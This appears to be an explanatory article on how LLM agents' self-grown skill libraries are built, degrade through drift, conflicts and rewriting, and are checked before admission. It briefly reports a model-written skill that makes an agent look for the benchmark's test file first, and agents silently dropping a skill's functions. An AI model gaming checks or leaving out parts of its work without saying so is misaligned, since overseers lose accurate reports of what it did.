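# Keeping an LLM agent's growing skill library stable: how new skills are checked, reviewed and maintained

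## What a skill library is and how an agent extends it

A skill library is a collection of reusable procedures, called skills, that an agent built on a large language model (LLM) can use. Skills are stored in files outside the model's weights (the numbers set by training), so a person or a program can add, change or delete one without retraining the model. Some libraries contain only skills written by people. Others grow automatically. Software collects records of the agent's runs, a language model turns recurring mistakes or successes into new skills, and the agent can use those skills on later tasks. These additions can improve the agent, but they can also make it worse, because a skill drawn from old tasks may not suit new ones.

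### The agent loop

An agent is a language model run in a loop. At each step, the model receives the task and a record of everything so far, and proposes an action. A surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. *ReAct* (2022) introduced a version of this loop in which the model also writes out reasoning between actions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers need facts from more than one article, ReAct with access to Wikipedia beat models that produced only actions.

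A minimal web-search agent needs three actions. SEARCH sends a query and returns short snippets, READ opens one of the documents found, and FINAL gives the answer and ends the run. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes HASP, a system built around such an agent, and includes an example of a failed run. The agent had to name the husband of the prominent Walton family member who died after John Walton's death in 2005. The correct answer is Sam Walton. The agent searched three times, twice with identical words, opened no documents, and answered "Bruce Walton", a name that appears in none of the snippets.

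The model habitually answers before reading, and a skill is a way to write the correction down once. In a second run of the same question, with HASP's library switched on, the model found that Helen Walton had died in 2007 and proposed FINAL with "Sam Walton", again without having opened a document. This time a skill replaced the action with READ and logged the reason as "Searched but never read; forcing read". The document only confirmed the answer the model had already proposed. The better result in this run probably owes more to another skill, which had told the model at the start to look up each person separately.

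### What a skill looks like

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, defines a skill as a reusable procedure that an agent can call later. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into four parts: a condition under which it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition under which it is finished, and an interface (a name, inputs and outputs) through which other programs can call it. The read-first skill's trigger, the condition under which it applies, is that the agent is about to answer and has read nothing. Its policy is to open the most promising document, and it is finished once the document is open. Unlike a skill, a tool such as SEARCH has no trigger of its own and performs a single operation. A plan serves one task and is then discarded, while a memory records what happened but not how to act.

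The simplest form of skill is written advice, such as "Read at least one source before you answer." The advice is added to the model's context (the text the model is given), and the model may or may not follow it.

Written as code, the same skill checks whether the proposed action is FINAL and whether the record contains a READ. If the action is FINAL and nothing has been read, the code replaces the action with a different one. HASP calls such skills program functions. Other code skills carry out a whole task on request, such as crafting a tool in a game, and don't change the agent's other decisions.

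A SKILL.md package can hold both text instructions and code. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the package as a folder containing a text file, SKILL.md, that begins with a name and a description. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of every installed skill. It reads the rest of the file if the skill seems relevant, and opens other files or runs scripts only when the task requires them. Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF forms, with a script that extracts the form fields without loading the script or the PDF into the model's context. One of HASP's own packages contains the read-first rule as text and code for a different job, shortening search queries of more than fifteen words.

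Whether skills are written as text or code affects how much they help. Liu and colleagues ran the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three sets of multi-step search questions. It answered 31.2% correctly in a plain loop, 20.5% with skills only as text, and 51.0% with skills as code. On programming problems, however, skills as text beat the plain loop, 61.2% to 54.5%. These results come from one team and a model with seven billion parameters, and a larger model may well follow written advice more reliably.

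### From Voyager to SKILL.md

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early library of code skills, built by an agent of the same name that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed tasks of rising difficulty and wrote a program for each. The program ran in the game, and GPT-4 revised it using error messages and reports such as "2 more planks needed", for up to four rounds. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task was done. If it approved, Voyager added the program to the library, indexed by an embedding of its description. An embedding is a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For each new task, Voyager retrieved the five closest skills, and new programs could call old ones.

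Removing the critic cut the number of different items that the agent discovered by 73%. The critic also made mistakes, such as not recognising spider string as evidence that the agent had killed a spider. The library's own effect is clearest in tests in a new game world, on tasks that Voyager had not seen. With its library, Voyager obtained a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after an average of 19 rounds of prompting. Without it, two of the three attempts succeeded, after an average of 36 rounds. For a golden sword, a lava bucket and a compass, both versions succeeded every time, and the library saved between 6 and 12 rounds. Three attempts per task is weak evidence, and the comparison is only between having a library and having none. It doesn't test whether a large library serves an agent better than a smaller, cleaner one, a question that was easy to avoid in Minecraft because the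 game's rules are fixed.

Skills reached everyday coding agents later. Anthropic launched its Agent Skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. According to The Decoder's *Agent skills look great in benchmarks but fall apart under realistic conditions*, OpenAI's Codex and a range of open-source projects quickly adopted the idea, and researchers later gathered 34,198 distinct, freely licensed skills from public collections. People can write skills by hand, but Anthropic also said it hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate them on their own. Research has moved in the same direction. Of the 124 papers that Li examined, up to the end of May 2026, two date from 2023 and 103 from 2026.

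### The growth cycle

Automatic growth starts with records of the agent's runs. In the full version of HASP's cycle, the agent works through about 250 questions with its current library, and the software records every run and then looks for recurring failures. It checks each failed run against twelve hand-written rules, one of which flags a final answer given before any READ. A teacher, here a stronger model that HASP uses in several roles, also describes each failure in general terms. The software merges near-duplicate descriptions and discards any group with fewer than three cases, so that a one-off failure does not produce a skill.

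Next, the student, the model that acts in the tasks, writes a candidate skill as text plus code for each remaining group, with at most five candidates per round. Suppose one of them is the read-first skill. Before it enters the active library, it must pass any admission gates the system has, which are tests for proposed skills. If it passes, it stays there unused until a later question makes it relevant. HASP first selects skills that seem to fit the question, either by asking the teacher or by simple rules, and then evaluates their triggers at every step. When the agent tries to answer without reading, the skill activates, and the record of that run becomes material for the next round. For its main training run with a growing library, HASP used a lighter version of the cycle, which samples 20 failed runs, skips the grouping and takes at most three proposals.

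Voyager stored skills that had succeeded. *ALIGNEVOSKILL* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead learns only from failures, on the reasoning that a success shows the library is already good enough for that task.

A sensible diagnosis does not guarantee a useful skill. Liu and colleagues report that the skills HASP developed to stop an agent from answering without reading produced an average gain of 0.4 percentage points over four rounds, with individual rounds ranging from −1.7 to +1.7. The reported results change in steps of about 1.7 points, which is what one question in a set of sixty would produce, so the measured effect is close to zero. Skills for a related fault, answering too early, gained 11.1 points on the same measure.

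### The update rule

Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the whole cycle into one line:

L(r+1) = U(L(r), E(r))

L(r) is the library in round r, and E(r) is the new experience, which consists of the runs collected in that round and the verdict on each. U is the update procedure, which covers everything from finding failures to admitting skills. In their own system, U only adds skills. It writes one candidate skill for each failed run and adds the best-scoring 20% to the library. In general, U can also rewrite, merge or delete skills, and Li lists ten such operations.

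The rule leaves out the model's weights because they stay fixed here. If the same model does better with L(r+1) than with L(r), on the same tasks and with the same tools, the improvement is therefore due to the library or to chance. Starting without any human-written skills, the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's success rate on the benchmark SkillLearnBench from 42.0% to 54.0%.

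When the student is also being trained, each round produces both a new library and new weights, so a change in results can't be attributed to the library alone. The two also affect each other. The library shapes the runs that the student learns from, and the retrained student makes different mistakes, so a skill written for the old student may have nothing left to correct. Liu and colleagues saw this happen with two of their skills, which after training no longer fired on any of the cases that had once triggered them.

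Training the model and growing the library can also interfere with each other. Liu and colleagues trained the student with a fixed library and with a growing one. When they trained on only the best-scoring runs, the growing library raised average accuracy on search questions from 59.3% to 60.3%. When they used on-policy distillation, which trains the student on corrected versions of its own current behaviour, the growing library lowered it from 62.5% to 56.7%. They conclude that changing the model and library together can be less stable. That conclusion is somewhat weakened because the whole drop comes from one of the three question sets, MuSiQue, where accuracy fell from 54.0% to 35.5%. Every other trained version scored between 35.5% and 38.0% on MuSiQue, so the 54.0% may be the outlier.

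### Measuring stability

A fair test uses held-out tasks, which were not used to train the model or to write or choose the skills. HASP reserves the first 200 questions of each search set for testing and builds its library from the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues split their tasks into three parts, develop skills on two and test on the third, then rotate the parts.

Questions with short answers are often scored by exact match, which counts an answer only if it is the same as the reference answer, usually ignoring trivial differences such as capitalization. After reading the document on Helen Walton, HASP's agent at first proposed just "Sam", which would have scored zero. Programming is usually scored by pass@1, the share of problems for which a model writes a program that passes the tests in a single attempt.

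Differences between such scores are in percentage points, not per cent. In their abstract, Liu and colleagues report a 25% improvement on search questions. The scores are 31.2% and 56.2%, a gain of 25 percentage points, or 80% in relative terms.

A growing library is stable if results on held-out tasks do not fall by more than chance would explain as the library changes. For a score near 60% on 200 questions, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so a two-point drop between versions is weak evidence of a real decline. The definition covers every version, since a library can make an agent perform worse for several rounds and recover before the final measurement. Li finds that benchmarks often report only the end result.

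Results can fall for two reasons. Library drift is a decline caused by the library's own growth or rewriting. For example, the read-first skill might work well until the library gains another skill that requires another search before every answer, and the agent runs out of steps trying to follow both. Staleness is a decline caused by an outside change that makes a stored skill wrong. If the search tool's provider removes the READ action and returns full documents at once, the read-first skill will force an action that no longer exists.

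One can distinguish library drift from outside change by holding one side fixed. If an old version of the library still does well on today's tasks and tools while the newest version does worse, the library has drifted. If a frozen library and an unchanged model do worse than they did months ago on the same tasks, something outside has changed. Benchmarks with fixed questions and tools can reveal only drift, while an agent working on the live web is exposed to both at once.

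## How added and rewritten skills make an agent worse

A new skill can cause library drift by making the others harder to find. It may also activate on the wrong task, contradict or duplicate an existing skill, or carry an error into later work. Changing an old skill can remove the details that made it useful.

### Finding the right skill

An agent with five skills can read all five descriptions and choose, but an agent with thousands has to search, and it may miss the right skill or load a wrong one. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured the effect with 34,198 skills from two public directories. They took 84 tasks from *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that pairs each task with curated skills that people wrote for it. Three models attempted every task three times under each of six conditions. The table gives the share of attempts that passed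 for two of the models.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, loaded only if the agent chooses | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills among distracting ones, five in total | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Search of the whole collection plus the curated skills | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Search of the collection without the curated skills | 38.4% | 19.7% |
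| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

The third model, Kimi K2.5, passed 38.9% when it could choose among the curated skills, 19.8% when it searched a collection without them, and 21.8% with no skills.

Claude lost 17.0 points between the first condition and the fifth, 11.9 of them before it had to search, when it could see only a handful of skills. It often left useful skills unopened. When free to choose, it loaded all the curated skills in 49% of its runs, and in 31% once distracting skills were added. It lost another 3.4 points when it had to search the whole collection. Even the best search method, in which the agent revises its query after looking at the results, put only 65.5% of the curated skills among the first five results. Claude lost the last 1.7 points when the researchers removed the curated skills, so that drop came from missing skills rather than a failure to find them. Liu, Ji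 and colleagues did not vary the size of the collection, so we can't tell from their results how fast the damage grows with size.

The Decoder reports that in an earlier test by the web-hosting company Vercel, a coding agent also did not retrieve the available skill in 56% of cases, and its pass rate was the same as with no documentation. A plain text file that was always in the agent's context raised the pass rate to 100%, while the skill system reached 79% at best.

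The curated skills set a high standard for the comparison because they fit their tasks closely. For example, one task is to find flood days at water-gauging stations. Its three skills supply the interface for downloading water levels, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days, which together nearly solve the task. An agent's own library will rarely fit a new task that well.

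There is also weaker evidence that the public skills did harm than that they failed to help. Kimi scored 2.0 points lower than it did without skills and Qwen 0.8 points lower, but each figure rests on 252 attempts and has a standard error of at least 2.5 points, so both gaps could easily be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for which nobody had written skills, searching the same collection raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's stayed about the same.

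Many people wrote the skills in this large library for many purposes, and the agents wrote none of them. A library that an agent grows from its own tasks should be more relevant to its next task, but the skills are more likely to resemble one another, which makes the right one harder to pick.

The effect of a wrong pick on task success is less certain. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, gave agents pools of 5 to 100 skills, each containing the right skill for the task. As the pools grew, the right skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of the skills agents used. Similar-looking distractors also made the right skill harder to identify, yet task success stayed stable. A related skill sometimes gave the agent a good enough procedure, and the right skill did not guarantee success. *SkillNet* (2026), however, found that agents with access to more than 2,000 skills did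 worse than agents given the correct skills directly, especially on hard tasks. A strong model can probably do an easy task without a skill, so a failed search does little harm there.

### Skills that fire on the wrong task

A skill can also do harm on tasks it was not written for, which is called interference. *SkillAxe* (2026) identifies activation outside the intended scope as a common source of harm from skills. Most agents choose skills by comparing the meaning of the task with the meaning of each skill's description, so they can choose the wrong skill when tasks sound alike but need different treatment. *SkillAxe* therefore extracts phrases from the description that indicate when the skill should activate and when it should not, and checks new tasks against both. If the trigger is too narrow, the agent won't use the skill on some tasks where it would help.

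A trigger written in code does not depend on a description, but it can still be too broad. For example, the read-first skill forces an unnecessary step when a search snippet already contains the answer, and an agent with a limited number of steps may run out.

Even a skill that matches the task can make an agent perform worse. *SkillsBench* compares runs with and without skills on tasks where the skills lowered the pass rate. On a task about arranging exam blocks, the rate fell by 7.4 points because a generic recipe displaced a better strategy that the agent used without the skill. On a cruise-control task, it fell by 5.6 points because the skill led the agent to use a heavy optimization procedure when a simpler one would have produced a valid answer. On a task about detecting data theft over a network, it fell by 7.4 points because the skill required a framework that the agent could not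 debug. These tasks were examined because their results were negative, so chance may account for part of each drop. Comparing the runs provides better evidence than the size of the drops, since it shows where the agent changed its approach.

*Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) gives a coding example in which a skill's last step was to commit and document the work. The agent with the skill stopped there. Without the skill, the same agent went on to validate its work, and the tests depended on that validation. There was only one run with the skill and one without, so the example shows how this harm can happen but not how often. On a third of the tasks where the run without the skill already passed at least 90% of the unit tests, the run with the skill used at least 1.5 times as many tokens and did no better on the tests.

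### Skills that contradict each other

Two skills that each work alone can fail when installed together, just as software packages can conflict on the same machine. *One Skill Too Many* (2026) studies this problem in coding agents. It pairs each of a set of skills installed in public projects with a second, harmless skill that does the same job. It examines which of the first skill's core functions the agent stops performing, and whether the agent tells the user. Earlier benchmarks never installed two skills for the same job, so they could not detect one taking over from the other.

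*One Skill Takes Over* (2026) puts two skill files in an agent's context with equal rank, and finds that most of the instructions the agent drops don't conflict with anything. Suppose one skill for commit messages requires a ticket number and a list of the tests run, and another requires a single-line summary in the present tense. The two skills conflict only on length, but an agent that follows the second may also leave out the ticket number, even though it would fit on the line. A search for contradictory sentences would therefore miss most of the dropped instructions. A designer also can't rely on a rule about which skill takes priority, since *One Skill Takes Over* cites work in which models often failed to follow a stated priority even between simple formatting rules.

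The number of skill pairs that could conflict grows faster than the library. Ten skills form 45 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. Most pairs are never used in the same task, but in *SkillsBench*, skills help less on tasks that use four or more of them than on tasks that use fewer, and conflicting guidance is one suggested cause.

### Errors that later tasks inherit

A wrong skill can spoil every later task that uses it. *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for following a skill library through a sequence of tasks. It has 166 tasks in 20 families, drawn from work such as financial reporting, stock planning and document repair. The tasks in a family share a workflow but differ in subject and file format. For example, one family involves applying weighted risk formulas to spreadsheets about hospitals, ports and factories.

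An agent starts each task family with an empty library and works through eight or nine tasks in order of difficulty. After each task, the model receives the record of its run and a description of what an automatic checker found missing or incorrect. It then writes a patch that can add, change or delete skill files, and the patch takes effect without any check or review. Because the library doesn't carry over between families, the benchmark tests short histories of similar tasks and largely avoids the search problem.

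Zhao and colleagues ran 11 models with and without a growing library. Six completed more tasks with the library, one completed the same number and four completed fewer. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, going from 104 tasks to 118. GPT 5.3 Codex lost the most, going from 87 to 77. The other three models that did worse each lost only one task, which means little.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the run records that once a wrong skill enters the library, later tasks often inherit its mistake, but they give no count of how often this happened. The result for GPT 5.3 Codex is consistent with this conclusion. It kept about one skill per family and used a stored skill on 85% of tasks, so a mistake in that one skill would affect nearly every task in the family. But GPT 5.4 also kept about one skill per family and used a stored skill on 81% of tasks, and it gained six tasks, so relying on a single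 skill can increase either the benefit or the harm.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a skill that teaches a correct lesson but supplies a faulty script. The lesson is that openpyxl, a common Python library, writes formulas into a workbook without calculating them, so a checker that reads the stored results finds empty cells. The script is meant to calculate the results and insert them. Its comments list lookups, arithmetic and statistics among the formulas it handles, but the code handles only formulas that copy another cell, such as =B12. It skips all other formulas, reports how many values it has inserted and finishes without an error. An agent that trusted the comments would leave most of its formula cells empty. The skill limits the damage by having the agent check every formula cell and run the tests before it finishes.

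The same skill has the agent start by looking for the file that contains the tests. This helps in a benchmark, where such a file may exist, but it is of little use to someone who wants a spreadsheet filled in.

Zhao and colleagues think models differ more in repairing skills than in writing them. Nearly all the models could produce some skill after a task, but fewer could recognise that a stored skill was wrong, correct it and then do better. This may be why the same procedure helped Claude Opus 4.6 complete 14 more tasks but made no difference to several other models.

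### Near-duplicates

*SKILLFLOW* instructed models to update an existing skill when it already covered the task, rather than create a parallel one. Some models created parallel skills anyway. Qwen-Coder-Next wrote 5.45 skills per family and Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote 5.2, more than one for every two tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1.05. Both Qwen models completed one fewer task with a skill library than without one. Zhao and colleagues describe this as fragmentation, in which overlapping skills accumulate and none develops into a reliable general procedure.

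Neither Qwen model benefited from its skill library. Qwen-Coder-Next used a stored skill on only 12% of tasks, so most of its library went unused, but Qwen3-Coder-480B used one on 67% of tasks and benefited no more. Across all 11 models, the evidence that a small library causes better results is weak. A stronger model may both write fewer skills and use them better, and GPT 5.3 Codex had one of the smallest libraries but the largest drop in performance.

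Duplicates are still worth avoiding. Voyager retrieves the five skills closest to a task, so five versions of one skill could fill every place and exclude another skill the task needs. Correcting an error in one version leaves it in the others. Duplicates also split the record of use. If a system retires skills that rarely help, five copies of a good skill may each have too few uses to judge.

### Edits that damage good skills

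A system can avoid some duplicates by editing old skills in place, but this causes other problems. In *SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026), a teacher agent improves a student agent's skill library while the student's weights stay fixed. When the student fails a training task, the teacher attempts the same task. A third agent, which runs on the teacher's model, compares the two runs and writes a patch to the skill file. The student then retries the task with the patched file. If the student still fails, the third agent can revise the patch up to two times. The patch enters the library only if the student succeeds.

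In the full method, the third agent can also look up earlier edits and the runs that prompted them. Shi and colleagues tested the method without this access, using Qwen3.5-4B as the student and Qwen3.7-plus as the teacher. They describe three kinds of damage, which they call skill drift.

In case-specific drift, each edit fits a rule to the latest example. One rule dealt with numbers in answers to questions about scanned documents. The agent first edited it to keep units, as in "10 mg", then to drop units already given in the question, such as "kg" or "%", and later changed it again for currency. Each edit made sense for the document that prompted it, but the agent couldn't see the rule's history, so it didn't know which earlier cases the rule still had to cover. When it could see the history, it separated the cases into two stable rules.

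Bloat is the accumulation of rules that are correct but too specific. From 80 spreadsheet training tasks, the system without history built a file of 50 rules and 2,930 words. Some rules repaired particular cells, such as P6:Q6 or C4:F6, which will hold something else in the next workbook. With the history, the agent merged the same kind of evidence into 6 rules and 522 words, covering operations such as looking up values and cleaning numbers.

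A destructive update overwrites something that worked. One spreadsheet rule explained how to calculate a bonus that rises in tiers with income, including how to read currency amounts and where each tier begins and ends. After a later failure on a conditional sum, the agent shifted the same rule towards a general instruction to write executable code instead of pseudo-code. The edit fixed the new failure but weakened the bonus calculation. When the agent had access to the history, it kept the two as separate rules.

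The edit history mattered much more on some test sets than on others. On spreadsheets, the student scored 9.3% with no skills, 24.3% with the full method and 14.6% without the edit history. On a set of advanced mathematics questions, the scores were 22.4%, 54.8% and 27.4%. On scanned documents they were 86.9%, 89.3% and 87.4%, and on search questions the history made no difference. Drift removed most of the benefit of skills on spreadsheets and mathematics, but the damaged libraries still beat having none. Each score comes from a single evaluation run, but gaps as large as those in mathematics are hard to attribute to chance.

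In Shi and colleagues' mathematics results, removing the history halved the score, although the skill file had five rules without the history and four with it. The content of the rules must have mattered more there than their number. The student also received the whole skill file in its prompt, so it never had to search for a rule. These results suggest a different cause of bloat from the burden of choosing among many rules, which Shi and colleagues partly blame.

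### Rewriting without feedback

In *SKILL-KD*, every edit responds to a failure, but systems also rewrite skills without any results to guide them, for instance to shorten a long skill or adapt it to another project. By default, the open-source Hermes Agent edits skills without testing the changes. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of such rewriting. A model was given an expert's skill and a one-sentence topic, and was asked to identify problems and improve the skill without seeing any tasks, runs or scores. It then rewrote its own version, and so on for thirty rounds. The model changed only the text, not any scripts that came with the skill.

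Six models each rewrote skills and then used their own versions on the 87 tasks of *SkillsBench*. Each task had one expert skill, so the models did not have to choose between skills. If rewriting helps a model by putting a skill into words that suit it, the benefit should have appeared in this test.

Every model did worse after thirty rewrites, with losses ranging from 10.3 to 23.0 points. The average pass rate was 7.1 points lower after the first rewrite, 10.9 points lower after five and 14.6 points lower after thirty. One model gained 2.3 points after its first rewrite before losing ground, and another lost 13.8 points immediately and later recovered a little. On LogicBench, a set of reasoning questions, thirty rewrites reduced the average score from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as the models scored without a skill. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, the score fell from 89.7%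 to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models scored without a skill.

To explain the decline, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from the one-sentence topic alone. These show what the model writes without seeing the expert's text. The researchers call this the model's prior. They compared distinctive words and found that rewriting made the expert's text more like the model's own versions for roughly the first five rounds, after which the resemblance stopped increasing. The pass rate kept falling, so the overall resemblance cannot fully explain the decline.

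The researchers split the expert skills into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code. For each item, another model judged how many of the ten self-written skills contained the same content, and whether the item survived rewriting with its full meaning. Averaged over models and benchmarks, 84.2% of the items found in all ten self-written skills were still there after thirty rounds, compared with 23.1% of the items found in none. The gap was also large when two other models repeated the judgments on 20 tasks.

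The items lost in rewriting are mostly those the expert had to supply. Of the expert-supplied items lost from the *SkillsBench* skills in the first rewrite, only 6% were present after thirty rounds, compared with 30% of the other lost items. Using a different model for the rewriting would probably not preserve them either, because when one model never wrote an item on its own, another model also never wrote it in 82% of cases.

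Next, Guo and colleagues put the lost items back and tested the skills again. They first removed any weakened versions of those items from the rewritten text, so that no skill would contain conflicting versions. The table shows the average scores.

| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
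| With lost items that the model sometimes writes itself | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| With lost items that the model never writes itself | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
| With all lost items | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

This is good evidence that the loss of content caused much of the decline, but weaker evidence that items the model would never write are worth more than others. On *SkillsBench*, restoring those items recovered 8.8 points, while restoring the others recovered 4.4. But the published loss rates imply that rewriting had removed about 2,550 of the first kind per model and only about 1,430 of the second, so the gain per restored item was similar. However, restoring the second kind after the first brought little further improvement, which suggests that the model could often fill those gaps itself.

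Guo and colleagues also tested SkillDiff, a method that keeps the expert's wording. It marks every item that none of the ten self-written skills contains and adds an instruction to follow the marked items exactly. The average pass rate on *SkillsBench* rose by 4.8 points. All six models improved, although the smallest gain, 1.1 points, is only about one task.

The skills in this experiment came from experts, and thirty rewrites without a single test is an extreme schedule. An agent may reproduce more of a skill when rewriting one it wrote itself. But the most valuable part of such a skill is often something the agent learned only through experience, such as an undocumented limit in a company's software. A model given a topic sentence would not write that down, so a later rewrite could easily remove it.

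Feedback reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In a small experiment that Guo and colleagues cite, a model revised its own skills over four rounds using the results of its runs, and its accuracy rose and then fell. They also cite a system that lost detail when it rewrote its context with feedback. Its designers switched to making small additions instead.

### What a gate can stop

An admission gate checks a proposed skill once, alongside the library as it is at that time, which is enough to catch some faults. An executable check can reject code that crashes. The faulty spreadsheet script would pass that check because it runs without an error, but a trial on a task that needs lookup formulas would expose it. Trials on tasks the skill was not written for can reveal a trigger that is too broad, and a comparison with existing skills can catch a near-duplicate. A trial with the rest of the library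 switched on can catch a contradiction between two skills if the trial tasks call for both.

How much a gate can catch depends on its trial tasks. All the patches behind the 50 spreadsheet rules in *SKILL-KD* had passed a gate, in which the student failed a task, received the patch and then succeeded. But a rule about cells P6:Q6 will pass if it is tested only on the workbook it came from. The system would have needed to try the rule on a different workbook to reject it.

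Even a well-designed gate can fail to detect that search is getting harder, because each skill adds so little to the difficulty. Suppose every new skill crowds the library enough to lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Fifty of them would lower it by 10 points. On a test of 200 questions, chance moves the score by far more than 0.2 points, so none of the fifty admissions would look harmful. The decline would show only if someone compared the current library with a much older version.

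Other faults appear only after a skill is admitted. A later skill may compete with it, or a change in an outside tool may make it stale. Rewrites also happen after admission. A system can send each new version back through the gate, but a test on the latest failure would have approved the edit that weakened the bonus rule, since the edit did fix that failure. The gate would also have to repeat tasks that the old version had solved, so the system would need to keep those tasks and the old version. When a model rewrites a skill with no tasks to test it on, the system cannot tell whether the new version is better or worse, and the results of Guo and colleagues suggest that it should keep the original.

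## Checking that a new skill runs

An executable check runs a proposed skill's code before the skill enters the library, to catch code that would crash or that the agent's software could not use. It needs no teacher or test questions, so it is practical to check every candidate. HASP can check all its code skills the same way because they are all structured as program functions.

### How a program function works

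A program function is a Python class containing two functions. At every step, the first function, should_activate, receives the agent's current state, the type of action the agent has proposed (SEARCH, READ or FINAL) and the content of that action, such as a query or an answer. If it returns true, HASP calls the second function, intervene, which can replace the action, add a note to the model's next input, or abstain and leave only a log entry. On search questions, 65.1% of interventions replaced an action and 34.9% added a note.

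In simplified pseudocode, the read-first skill looks like this:

```
class ReadBeforeFinal(ProgramFunction):

    should_activate(state, action_type, argument):
        return action_type == FINAL and not state.has_read

    intervene(state, action_type, argument, teacher=None):
        return Intervention(
            type = MODIFY_ACTION,
            new_action_type = READ,
            new_action_arg = "doc_0",
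            reason = "No document read yet")
```

In the successful run about the Walton family, `should_activate` returns true when the agent proposes the answer "Sam Walton", and `intervene` replaces that answer with a READ of `doc_0`, the first search result.

The state includes the question, the number of steps, searches and reads so far, the latest search results and the model's latest reasoning. When the student writes a new skill, the skill's trigger is not allowed to call a language model, so the same state should always give the same answer. The intervene function can call the teacher. For example, HASP's function for shortening long queries asks the teacher for a better query, or uses a fixed rule if there is no teacher. HASP also limits how often a function can replace an action, normally to twice per run, so that it can't send the agent back and forth indefinitely.

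On programming tasks, HASP's program functions only add notes. They scan the agent's code for signs of common mistakes, such as a missing check on a list's length, but can't edit it because HASP's designers considered automatic patching too risky.

### Where the candidates come from

HASP's growth cycle starts from failed runs. A search run counts as failed if its answer is not an exact match, so even a correct answer in the wrong form can lead to a new skill. HASP applies twelve hand-written rules to these runs. One flags any run of fewer than three steps as having ended too early. Another flags searches as repeated if the Jaccard similarity of two queries (the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across the two) is above 0.8.

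In the failed run about the Walton family, the agent searched for "Alice Walton death date" twice, which gives a similarity of 1. The rules also flag the run for answering without a READ and for giving an unsupported answer, since less than 30% of the answer's words appear in documents the agent had read. But the rule for focusing on the wrong person or thing would not flag it, because that rule covers only answers that share less than 30% of their words with the correct one, and "Bruce Walton" shares half its words with "Sam Walton".

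Some rules can also attribute a failure to the wrong cause. One flags an override as harmful whenever a program function replaced an action and the run failed, although the run might have failed without the override. The skills HASP developed in response changed the score by 0.0 points in one round and by −1.7 points, or about one question, in the next.

The teacher describes a failure using the question, the correct answer, the agent's answer and a shortened record of the steps. It also suggests when a skill should act and what it should do.

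HASP merges failure descriptions in the same category if their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.5. Because this compares words and not meanings, it can miss duplicates such as "answered before opening any source" and "gave a final response without reading documents", which have no words in common. HASP then sorts the failures into broad groups based on its existing skills. Among groups with at least three cases, it prioritizes those that differ most from what the library already covers.

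The student then writes up to five candidates per round. Over five rounds on search questions, the library accepted 18 candidates from five families, all with the same names as hand-written rules. The HASP paper concludes that the student rediscovered these types of failure from the data, since it saw descriptions of the failures but not the rules' names. This evidence is weak because the rules' findings go into the same pool as the teacher's descriptions, and the student is unlikely to have arrived at a name like no_read_before_final by coincidence.

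### The four checks

HASP checks each candidate skill in a sandbox, a test environment with simple stand-ins for the parts of HASP that the code needs. It first checks that the code parses as valid Python. HASP adds the code of accepted skills to one shared file, so a missing bracket in one skill could stop every generated skill in the file from loading.

The second check is that the code contains a class of the right kind, with both functions and the right inputs for each. The third runs the code nine times, once for each combination of three made-up states and three action types. In the first state the agent is at step 1 and has read nothing. In the second it is at step 5 and has read two documents. In the third it is at step 12, with empty search results and contradictory sources. The candidate fails if any call causes an error. The fourth check is that `intervene` returns an `Intervention`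 object, the only form of answer that HASP can act on.

Suppose the student proposes the read-first skill above and also a broken version with the same trigger. The broken version tries to open state.best_document, a field that HASP does not supply.

| Check | Read-first skill | Broken version |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | Pass | Pass |
| The class has both functions, with the right inputs | Pass | Pass |
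| Nine mock calls run without an error | Pass | Fails on FINAL in the first state |
| The result is an Intervention | Pass | Not reached |

The broken version parses because Python doesn't look up the field until the code runs. The error appears in the first state, where the agent has read nothing, so the trigger fires on FINAL. In the second state the agent has read two documents, so the trigger stays off and the error could remain hidden. If the student corrected the field but returned the word "READ" instead of an Intervention, the candidate would fail the fourth check.

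HASP gives conflicting accounts of the checks used in its main training run. In one, the run uses a lighter growth cycle that checks only that the code parses and that no existing skill has the same name, so it would admit the broken version. The other describes an experiment on the same run in which all four checks were in use, and removing them while keeping teacher review cut average accuracy from 60.3% to 47.2%. If a broken function does enter the library, its errors disable that skill while the agent is working.

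### Faults that pass

The four checks can't detect a wrong decision because they have no record of what a skill should do in each state. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) similarly says that passing the tests generated by SkillWeaver, a system that writes code skills for using websites, may show only that a function doesn't fail immediately.

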